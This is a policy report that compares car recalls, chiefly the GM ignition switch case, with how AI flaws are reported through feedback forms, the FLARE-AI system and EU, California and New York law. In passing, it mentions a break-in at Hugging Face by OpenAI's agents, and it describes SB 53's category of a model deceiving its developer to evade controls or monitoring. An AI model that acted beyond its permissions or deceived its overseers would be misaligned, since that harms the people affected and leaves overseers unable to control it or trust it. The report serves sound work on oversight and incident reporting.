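These figures don't show how many recalls began with a complaint. A manufacturer that acts without pressure from NHTSA may have learned of the fault from its own customers. NHTSA said that many of the nearly 900 recalls in 2020 began with a complaint from the public, but gave no number.

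Complaints far outnumber investigations. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 76,304 complaints from vehicle owners between April 2025 and March 2026, along with 1,008 new recalls and 38 new investigations, or about 2,000 complaints for each investigation. But a few complaints can be enough to prompt an inquiry. In December 2025, NHTSA opened one into whether the repairs from an earlier recall had failed, and its *Recall 23V-413 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) lists only 20 complaints. Complaints are especially useful after a recall repair because the manufacturer believes it has already fixed the fault.

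### The General Motors ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related models from General Motors (GM), the ignition key turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the switch from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, more than ten years after the first complaints. By June 2015, the company's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

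Drivers described the fault accurately and early. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times when a knee touched the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In June 2005, a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." The dealer's service manager had made the engine shut off the same way with his own knee.

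GM's engineers knew about the weak switch before any of these drivers did. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, a prototype had failed the company's own specification, and the engineer in charge approved the switch anyway in 2002. When customers and journalists reported stalls in 2004 and 2005, GM considered several repairs but rejected a change to the key's head that would have prevented many of the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car.

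In February 2005, GM instead sent a notice to dealers but not to customers. The notice, quoted in Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch*, warned that the engine could stall and advised dealers to tell customers to remove unessential items from their key chains. CBS News reported that GM left the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers because it was a "hot" word that might suggest a more serious safety problem.

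Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate the delay, interviewed more than 230 people. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), he told the Senate that the engineers thought of a stalled car as an inconvenience for the customer and did not understand that the air bags stopped working when the key turned. They therefore argued about whether a repair was worth its cost, as they might have for a defect that did not affect safety.

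The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, did not accept this account. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group pointed out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls and that GM had itself lost a court case on the question. This is a strong objection to treating stalls as a matter of convenience, even by someone who knew nothing about the air bags. The individual engineers may not have known the case law, but GM as a company did.

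Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, was the first person known to have connected the switch with the air bags. While investigating a 2006 crash that had killed two teenage girls, he found the switch in the accessory position. He then searched NHTSA's public complaints and found five from owners whose Cobalts had switched off while moving. His February 2007 report concluded that the key had probably turned and prevented the air bags from inflating. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion that year. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* quotes Valukas as calling this "the correct answer that GM engineers did not accept until January 2014".

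GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June 2007, but coded the crash as involving none of the listed parts. Two NHTSA employees read the report and did not mention the switch in their notes. In November, an agency panel considered whether to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, based on 29 crashes and four deaths, and decided not to. Its members believed the air bags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road, and an investigator had found that the rate of complaints was similar to that for comparable cars. The panel asked for someone to watch for new cases, but nobody took over when the employee doing this left in 2008.

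| Who | What they knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | The engine stopped when something touched the key | Knowledge that the air bags stopped working too |
| GM's engineers in 2004–2005 | The switch was weak and cars were stalling | The same knowledge about the air bags |
| GM's air bag investigators | Air bags were failing to inflate in Cobalts | The link to the switch |
| NHTSA's staff | Both problems, from complaints and crash reports | Training in when air bags should inflate |
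| The state trooper | Both problems and the link between them | Any power over GM's cars |

An explanation of the fault existed by 2007, but the complaints and reports about it were spread across several categories, including steering, engine cooling, electrical systems and headlights.

GM had made the fault harder to trace. In 2006, the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. Investigators later saw that crashes in newer Cobalts followed a very different pattern, but they could not explain it because the records listed the same switch. The engineer told them he had never changed it. In 2013, an expert hired by a crash victim's lawyer compared old and new switches and found the difference.

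Valukas concluded that GM's staff lacked urgency and accountability. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) highlights a product safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. When GM published the findings, it announced in *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014) that they revealed no conspiracy or cover-up. The following year, it admitted to prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers. Staff investigating the crashes, along with some supervisors and lawyers, knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the air bags, but GM took another 20 months to tell NHTSA. For part of that time, its dealers sold used cars with the faulty switch and certified that their ignition systems were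 safe.

### Penalties for late reporting

GM paid a then-record $35 million civil penalty in May 2014 for missing the five-day deadline, according to *General Motors Settles Criminal Case Over Ignition Switches*. In 2015 it forfeited another $900 million to settle the criminal case and accepted an independent monitor. Toyota had forfeited $1.2 billion shortly before for deliberately hiding defects from NHTSA, the DOT Office of Inspector General told the Senate in 2014.

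By March 2014 GM had recalled more than two million cars for the faulty switch, so the $35 million penalty came to less than $17.50 per car, still well over ten times what the rejected change to the key would have cost. A penalty for concealment might have influenced the people who kept quiet from 2012, but it could hardly have influenced the engineers who believed in 2005 that they had nothing to conceal. AI company staff who classify a failure as a quality problem would be in the same position as those engineers, and a larger fine for late reports would not correct the classification.

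### What delays a recall or brings it forward

GM's delay came from a mistaken view of the hazard, a hidden design change and, at the end, concealment. The regulator, NHTSA, added delays of its own. About 70% of the investigations it opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, but the auditors found that officials preferred cases they expected to win. In 2013, officials declined to investigate headlights that went out, despite about 400 complaints, partly because they doubted an investigation would lead to a recall. Screeners learned from such refusals and stopped proposing similar cases.

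Scrutiny seems to make companies issue more recalls. GM issued 77 in 2014, the year of its ignition switch scandal, and no company had issued more in a year until Ford's 152 in 2025, according to FOX 9's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*. GM more likely lowered its threshold for calling something a defect than suddenly began making worse cars, since the ignition switch recall covered models up to 11 years old. One company's record can't establish this, though.

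Researchers have studied recalls of medical devices that contain AI more systematically. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all of these devices through the 510(k) procedure, which doesn't require a new trial on people. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Of these events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events.

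The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that publicly traded companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. A device may have no recalls because few people use or check it.

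In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 authorised devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

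The researchers then estimated hazard ratios, which compare how fast recalls occur in two groups while holding other characteristics constant. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a ratio of 1.39, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with a large effect, a small one or none. Ren and colleagues counted a finding as evidence of higher risk if its probability was at least 80%, which is a lenient test. The pattern agrees with the earlier study, but the two studies cover largely the same devices, so they aren't independent evidence.

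### Who finds faults in AI devices and driving software

Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's public incident database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for reports of problems with each device. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so someone watching only the public databases would have had no warning of those recalls. The manufacturers may have discovered these faults themselves or heard about them privately from customers. The search relied on the names of devices and manufacturers, so it may also have missed some reports.

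When the databases contained reports about a recalled device, the most common type was about how people used it. Twelve recalled devices had a report of this type, 11 had one about the software and 10 had one about the output. The paper's summary states that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but these counts can't establish that, because a device can be reported for one problem and recalled for another.

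The causes that manufacturers give are not much clearer. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counted 162 recalls of AI devices. Manufacturers attributed 42% of these to software design. They were still investigating the cause of 23%, compared with 9% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. The difference may be because AI faults take longer to diagnose or because the AI recalls were more recent. The FDA checks that the stated cause makes sense, but the analysis comes mainly from the manufacturer. These data do not show whether a doctor, a patient or an engineer first noticed the problem.

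These devices are also a poor sample of current AI. Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and 692 of them were for radiology. A radiologist can check a device's reading against the scan, but a doctor can usually check an AI scribe's note only against memory.

Recalls of driving software are still rare. NHTSA's annual report lists four companies that recalled automated driving systems between 2022 and 2025: Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox. It doesn't record who found each fault. Who found a fault is less clear-cut here than for ordinary cars, because a robotaxi company is both the developer and the deployer of its vehicles. It has the driving logs and learns of crashes directly, but it may depend on a passenger, a cyclist or the police to learn about dangerous driving that its software didn't flag as unusual.

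### Why a third of recalled cars stay unrepaired

A recall fixes a car only if the owner brings it in. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The agency calculates the rate after the manufacturer has submitted at least five quarterly reports. The rate was about 87% for vehicles up to three years old and fell as they aged. For recalls from 2021, the rate was 61.5% for vehicles but below 20% for tyres, child seats and other equipment alike. Those products have no equivalent of vehicle registration, so manufacturers often don't know who owns them.

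Many owners who haven't had a recalled car repaired have probably never heard about the recall. Manufacturers must notify owners by first-class mail, but one manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with an unrepaired car might not be receiving its letters. When a pilot project sent people to owners' doors, nearly half of the registration details were wrong, mostly because the owner had moved or sold the car. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address every year. Owners can look up their car online, but only 18% of people in a 2019 survey had used NHTSA's website to do so.

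Owners who do get the letter may put off the repair because the dealer has inconvenient hours or gives them wrong information. Owners of older cars seldom use the manufacturer's dealers for servicing, so they have to make a special trip. In the recall of Takata air bags, the largest in US history, the number of repairs doubled in some cases after dealers got incentives to offer help such as mobile repairs and free towing. Making the repair easier evidently reaches people whom another letter would not.

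Manufacturers can now fix some vehicle faults with over-the-air software updates, so owners don't have to bring the car in. Between 2021 and 2025, recalls fixed at least partly this way covered about 21 million vehicles, counting a vehicle again each time it had such a recall. That was roughly one in seven of all vehicles recalled in those years.

### Cars and hosted AI models

The developer of a hosted AI model, one that runs on the developer's servers, can correct it for every user at once, without finding anyone's address. There are exceptions, such as models that people have downloaded and run themselves. Their developers may not know who has a copy, just as a carmaker may not know who owns a ten-year-old car that has been resold several times.

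Fixing the model also doesn't correct its earlier output. Suppose that 1,000 doctors each use an AI scribe for 20 consultations a day, and that a fault lasting 30 working days removes an allergy from one note in a thousand. The developer can repair the scribe overnight, but 600 of the 600,000 notes will still have a dangerous gap. If the developer has kept the recordings, it can run them through the corrected scribe and compare the new notes with the old ones. It then has to contact the clinics, and the clinics have to contact patients, who may have moved. The poor completion rates of car recalls suggest that many of these patients might not be reached.

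Deciding what counts as a defect would be harder for AI than for cars. NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls* defines the need for a recall as an unreasonable safety risk or a failure to meet minimum safety standards. The first criterion is vague, but decades of recalls and court cases have clarified it somewhat, and the second refers to written standards. Every language model makes some errors, so a developer can always describe an allergy missing from a note as part of the normal error rate. A regulator or a contract could set a limit in advance, such as one missing allergy per 10,000 notes that should list one. Anything above the limit would then be a defect, whatever the developer's staff thought of it. But GM's engineers had such a specification for the switch, and one of them approved a part that failed it, so someone outside the product's own team needs to check whether the limit is met.

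Car regulators can also connect an injury to a product. Every complaint about a Cobalt included the model year, which is how investigators noticed that the later cars were different. But the part number had not changed, and this misled them for years. AI developers can alter a model, its instructions or the servers it runs on without changing the name users see, as Anthropic did before its faults of 2025 and 2026. If a patient has an allergic reaction in March, the investigator needs to know which version of the scribe wrote the note in January. The version numbers in the label proposed earlier would identify it, if the developer gives every change a new number and keeps the old versions.

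Old versions also matter for testing. NHTSA buys cars from dealers and tests them against its standards, and a car on sale this month is usually much the same as one sold last month. A regulator that opened an account with an AI service would test only the current version. To examine the version behind a complaint, it would need the power to make the developer preserve that version and run it again. It would also have to work much faster than NHTSA does. Anthropic began to fix its six faults within 4 to 34 days, while NHTSA allows eight months for a preliminary evaluation.

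Besides legal powers, a regulator needs staff who understand the product. NHTSA had the trooper's report, the data from the crashed car and the authority to demand more information. In 2015, three of the screeners it assigned to air bags had no training in them. Its filter for manufacturers' reports could not open a newer type of Word file, so staff missed most of a group of relevant reports in 2012 and 2013 and didn't notice until after the recall. An AI regulator would face the same problem with a technology that changes faster.

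AI developers could copy the public complaint file more easily than any other part of the system. The trooper had one wrecked car and no access to GM's records, but he learned from five strangers' complaints that the crash was not a freak accident. Today, a doctor who notices that a scribe left out an allergy can send feedback to its developer but can't see whether other doctors have reported the same error. To protect patients' privacy, a public file would have to leave out the recording and most of the note. It could still list the product, version, date and kind of error, which is about as much as the trooper learned from NHTSA's website.

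## How AI failures are reported today, and what the law requires

A doctor who finds a patient's penicillin allergy missing from an AI-drafted note can click a thumbs down, type a comment, fill in a security form, submit a report to a public database or complain to a regulator. Each route collects different facts and goes to different people, who seldom see reports sent through the others.

| Route | What it captures | Who sees it |
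|---|---|---|
| Rating button | That the user disliked an output | The developer |
| Comment box or feedback command | The user's description, often with the conversation | The developer |
| Security or safety bounty form | A flaw in one company's systems and how to reproduce it | The developer, and often the firm that runs the bounty |
| Public incident database | An account of what happened | Anyone, if the database publishes it |
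| Regulator | An alleged breach of the law, or a grave incident | Officials, often in confidence |

A feedback command can also give the developer permission to open the conversation, which mattered during Anthropic's server faults of 2025.

Most bounty forms are meant for security flaws, so they don't suit a report about the missing allergy. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack, in which someone writes an input to make a model misbehave. It accepts reports of three and sends complaints about content to a separate channel. The AI Incident Database and a similar register, AIAAIC, accept hazards as well as incidents, so they could take the doctor's report before anyone was hurt. But neither can change the scribe, and a report without the patient's details may not give the developer enough information to find the cause.

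### FLARE-AI and the 12 systems it tries to connect

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a shared reporting website, also called FLARE-AI. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The table shows six of the 12 systems. CERT's coordination centre and MITRE are US organisations that help companies handle security flaws.

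| System | Fields (required) | Anonymous reports | Coordination with other organisations | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content reports | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, bug bounty | 7 (4) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, vulnerability form | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CERT coordination centre | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 53 (15) | No | Yes | No |
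| AI Incident Database | 19 (7) | Yes | No | Yes |

An ordinary user would probably choose OpenAI's content form, which offers none of the three features in the last columns. Users who submit a complaint can't learn from the form whether others have complained about the same thing.

Long forms don't always collect the right facts. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and where the person was. Claude, for example, can be reached through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave a blank box for everything else. Only CERT and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to, which the recipients consider critical for deciding what to fix first.

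People who report flaws want short forms, while those who receive the reports want detail. Suppose 100 people open a form. If it has six questions, 60 people might finish it and 20% of their reports might be usable, which gives the developer 12. If it has 30 questions, perhaps only 20 people finish, but 50% of their reports are usable, which gives 10. These numbers are invented, and a small change in either percentage would make the longer form produce more usable reports.

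FLARE-AI tries to avoid the choice by asking only the questions that fit the case. It starts with three that need a yes or a no:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. In the missing allergy case, if the patient hadn't been harmed, the doctor would answer no to both and skip the questions about attackers. A yes to the third question stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material as evidence can be a crime. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

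The website then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests who should get it. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. Sending one report to many companies matters because the same attack often works on several models. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project, says people often send a report to a single company and don't check whether others share the weakness.

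Adoption of FLARE-AI has barely started. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the website on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, calling it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. The experts consulted included nine people from AI developers and 14 academics, but the list has no category for hospitals, patients or other everyday users. These groups may find different parts of the form confusing.

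The scribe also illustrates a problem that Longpre and colleagues leave for future work, which is how to handle flaws that pass from one company's model into another company's product. The doctor may know only the scribe's brand name, so she can't tick the box for the model it uses. Shared routing could also add to the kind of workload that overwhelmed curl's maintainers, since a report sent to 12 companies has to be sorted by each of them.

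### Who must report, and how fast

Legal duties to report fall mainly on developers and cover only grave events. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must report what | To whom | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: serious incidents | National authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive cases | Duties on the systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
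| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers: serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
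| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody has to report; injured people can sue | Courts | None for reporting | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act attaches most of its duties to high-risk systems, which include tools that sort job applicants (Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Providers must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures people need to oversee it. They must also give their contact details, which would tell a clinic where to send a complaint. After selling the system, they must keep collecting data on how it performs.

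Deployers must monitor the system using those instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours in its draft guidance.

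The provider's deadline starts when either company becomes aware of the incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines in the table. The deadline is two days for widespread infringements and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. GM's unrecorded change to its ignition switch made such a search harder.

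A serious incident can involve indirect harm. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* discusses a draft whose examples include a wrong medical analysis that leads a doctor to make a decision that harms the patient. The missing allergy could cause harm in the same way if a second doctor relied on the note.

The EU has postponed much of this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the main requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The regulation did not postpone the incident-reporting article, which applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so the reporting duty appears to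 cover almost no systems until those rules take effect.

If a provider put a type of high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to it only after its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI products change often, so many may not stay exempt for long, depending on which updates count as significant.

An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. If it qualifies as a high-risk medical device, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, while physical injuries are covered by the EU's medical device rules. So if a European doctor's scribe leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes, the AI Act may not require anyone to report it.

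### Complaints and explanations under the Act

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act may complain to a national market surveillance authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the person to a decision. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page calls individual complaints an "essential contribution" to enforcement.

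The AI Office also accepts some complaints directly. It supervises systems in the largest online platforms and search engines and, with several exceptions, systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the complaint form requires the country and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. People can't use it to allege that providers of general-purpose models breached their duties under Articles 53 to 55. A user would need some knowledge of the Act to tell which problems qualify, and an ordinary wrong answer usually doesn't violate it.

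The July amendment lets the AI Office order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and keep the data and documents needed to check compliance. These powers would help the office investigate a good complaint. An order to keep data could stop a developer from deleting the version of a model that caused an injury, if the office acts in time.

Affected people will also have a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* page limits this right to decisions that a deployer bases on most kinds of Annex III system and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, who must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that the system had misread her employment dates. She would learn little about why, because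 the deployer does not have to give her a faithful explanation of the model's internal workings. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, a list of general factors would not be enough.

### California and New York

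California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
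- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so even a dramatic failure can fall outside all four. For example, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would have been reportable only if it had led to injury or catastrophic damage, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

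Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal, which accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Few outsiders could report an incident in the deception category, because the evidence would be inside the company. The law's protection for certain safety staff may matter more for those incidents.

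SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no such penalty. In the earlier invented example, hiding a failure was unprofitable only if the fine exceeded $4.5 million. SB 53's maximum is less than a quarter of that, and the largest developers probably have far more to lose from disclosure than the company in the example.

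New York began with a tougher bill. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

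The main difference is how quickly developers must report. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* summary. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York will also accept reports from the public and, according to IRMI, requires the same four items of information as California. Neither state's list includes the model's version, which the developers consulted about FLARE-AI said they needed.

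### Lawsuits and the FTC's demands

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people another way to obtain information. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient injured because an AI scribe left her allergy out of a note could sue the scribe's developer without proving negligence. She would still have to show that the scribe was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The developer can't reduce its liability just because the doctor who signed the note also made a mistake, though a court may consider that a doctor was expected to review the note when it decides whether the scribe was defective.

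Proving a defect from outside the company is hard, but the directive makes it somewhat easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

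The prospect of disclosure could help or hinder reporting. If a developer receives 50 complaints about missing allergies and does nothing, those complaints are strong evidence for a claimant, so the developer has a reason to fix the fault. It also has a reason to make complaints harder to send or to keep fewer records of them. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court case has yet shown which effect is larger.

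US regulators can also demand information after a failure occurs. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency was using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. Its inquiry could reveal failures that no incident law covers, but only at the companies the agency chooses to investigate. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs.

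### Reports received so far

It is too early to judge the new legal channels by their results. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of incidents starting on 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect, and New York's office will start in 2028. Both will publish only anonymised information. California also exempts the individual reports from its public records law, so outsiders may learn how many incidents the state reviewed without learning which products failed. The AI Office must publish its formal decisions against companies, but the public may never learn about complaints that lead to no decision.

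Incident databases are more open. Wang, Zhu and colleagues could analyse 695 incidents because two databases had published them. However, publishing an incident doesn't oblige the developer to respond, and counting entries wouldn't show how many failures were corrected. The best evidence that a report led to a repair is still an account of the feedback command in Claude Code, written by Anthropic, which makes the software.

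### Arguments over mandatory reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that developers shouldn't decide alone which failures outsiders hear about. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public. The European Commission (2025) lists accountability, timely corrective measures and public trust among the aims of its rules. A regulator could also notice the same failure at several companies, which a single developer can't do because it sees only its own incidents.

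Car safety partly supports this argument. GM could be punished for concealing the defect because it had a legal duty to report it, but that duty didn't lead to timely disclosure because the engineers didn't class the stalls as a safety problem. A duty to report a "serious incident" or "critical safety incident" has the same weakness if the developer decides which events meet the definition.

DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the AI Act's undefined terms, which make it hard to build a reporting process. Vague terms can lead cautious companies to report too much and others to report too little. The Commission has tried to help with draft guidance and a template. Under its template for general-purpose models, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may only partly reassure a company's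 lawyers, because the facts in the report could still interest someone who was injured.

Duplicate reporting is another burden, since one failure can fall under the AI Act, medical device law and two American state laws, each with its own deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal standard. Lawmakers have partly addressed the duplication. The AI Act narrows its reporting duty where another EU law already imposes an equivalent one, and SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict. The EU concluded in July that its rules for high-risk systems had created a heavier burden than expected, though its regulation gives no figure for the cost of incident reports alone.

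If a duty to report starts only when an organization learns of a failure, the organization can also benefit from not looking, as in the earlier example of the clinic that never checks its notes. The AI Act handles this better than California's SB 53 because it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow that description, but it lets them choose much of the method.

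Few of these objections apply to a narrow duty to report deaths, serious injuries or a model that escapes its developer's control, since such events should be rare and the developer will usually investigate them anyway. The objections are stronger against a duty to report every omitted allergy. A public complaint file like the one for cars would suit those failures better, if reporting were voluntary and the file accepted near misses. It would also need enough staff to read the reports, which the US car safety regulator did not have.

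## Whether users and developers are independent checks

A public complaint file would be most valuable if users catch failures that developers miss. The argument for having both groups look for failures has three steps:

1. Users and developers miss different failures.
2. Each can make its finding count, by correcting the failure or getting someone else to correct it.
3. Together, they therefore catch more than either would alone.

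The conclusion holds if users catch even one failure that developers miss and somebody acts on it. How much users add depends on how often the two groups miss the same failures.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose developers miss 40% of failures and users miss 50%. If the misses are independent, a failure that developers miss is no more likely than any other to escape users, so both miss 40% × 50%, or 20%. In general:

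**missed by both = d × u + r × √[d(1 − d) × u(1 − u)]**

Here d is the share of failures developers miss, u is the share users miss, and r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the share both groups would miss if their misses were independent. The second term raises that share when both groups tend to miss the same failures and lowers it when each tends to catch what the other misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × √(0.24 × 0.25), or about 12 percentage points. Adding this to the 20% from the first term leaves about 32% of failures uncaught.

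| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Caught only by users |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8% | 32% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.82 (the maximum at these miss rates) | 40% | 0% |

If users and developers miss different failures, as with missing allergies and rare server faults, their misses are negatively correlated, and fewer failures get past both groups than if the misses were independent. But some failures are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of all failures are obvious, with developers missing 10% and users 20%, and half are subtle, with developers missing 70% and users 80%. The averages are still 40% and 50%, but 29% of failures get past both groups, compared with 20% if their misses were independent. This happens even if neither group influences the other.

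A company can't observe this correlation directly, because nobody has a list of the failures that everyone missed. It could try a method ecologists use to count animals, which estimates a total from the overlap between two independent searches. If developers catch 600 of 1,000 failures, users catch 500, and the correlation is 0.5, about 422 failures will be on both lists. The method would then estimate the total as 600 × 500 ÷ 422, or about 710. The company would conclude that it had missed about 33 failures, when it had missed about 322.

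User reports reduce failures only if the developer acts on them. If users catch half of all failures and the developer acts on only a fifth of those, 90% of failures would not be corrected through user reports. Even if users and the developer miss failures independently, 36% of failures would remain uncorrected, compared with 40% if users reported nothing.

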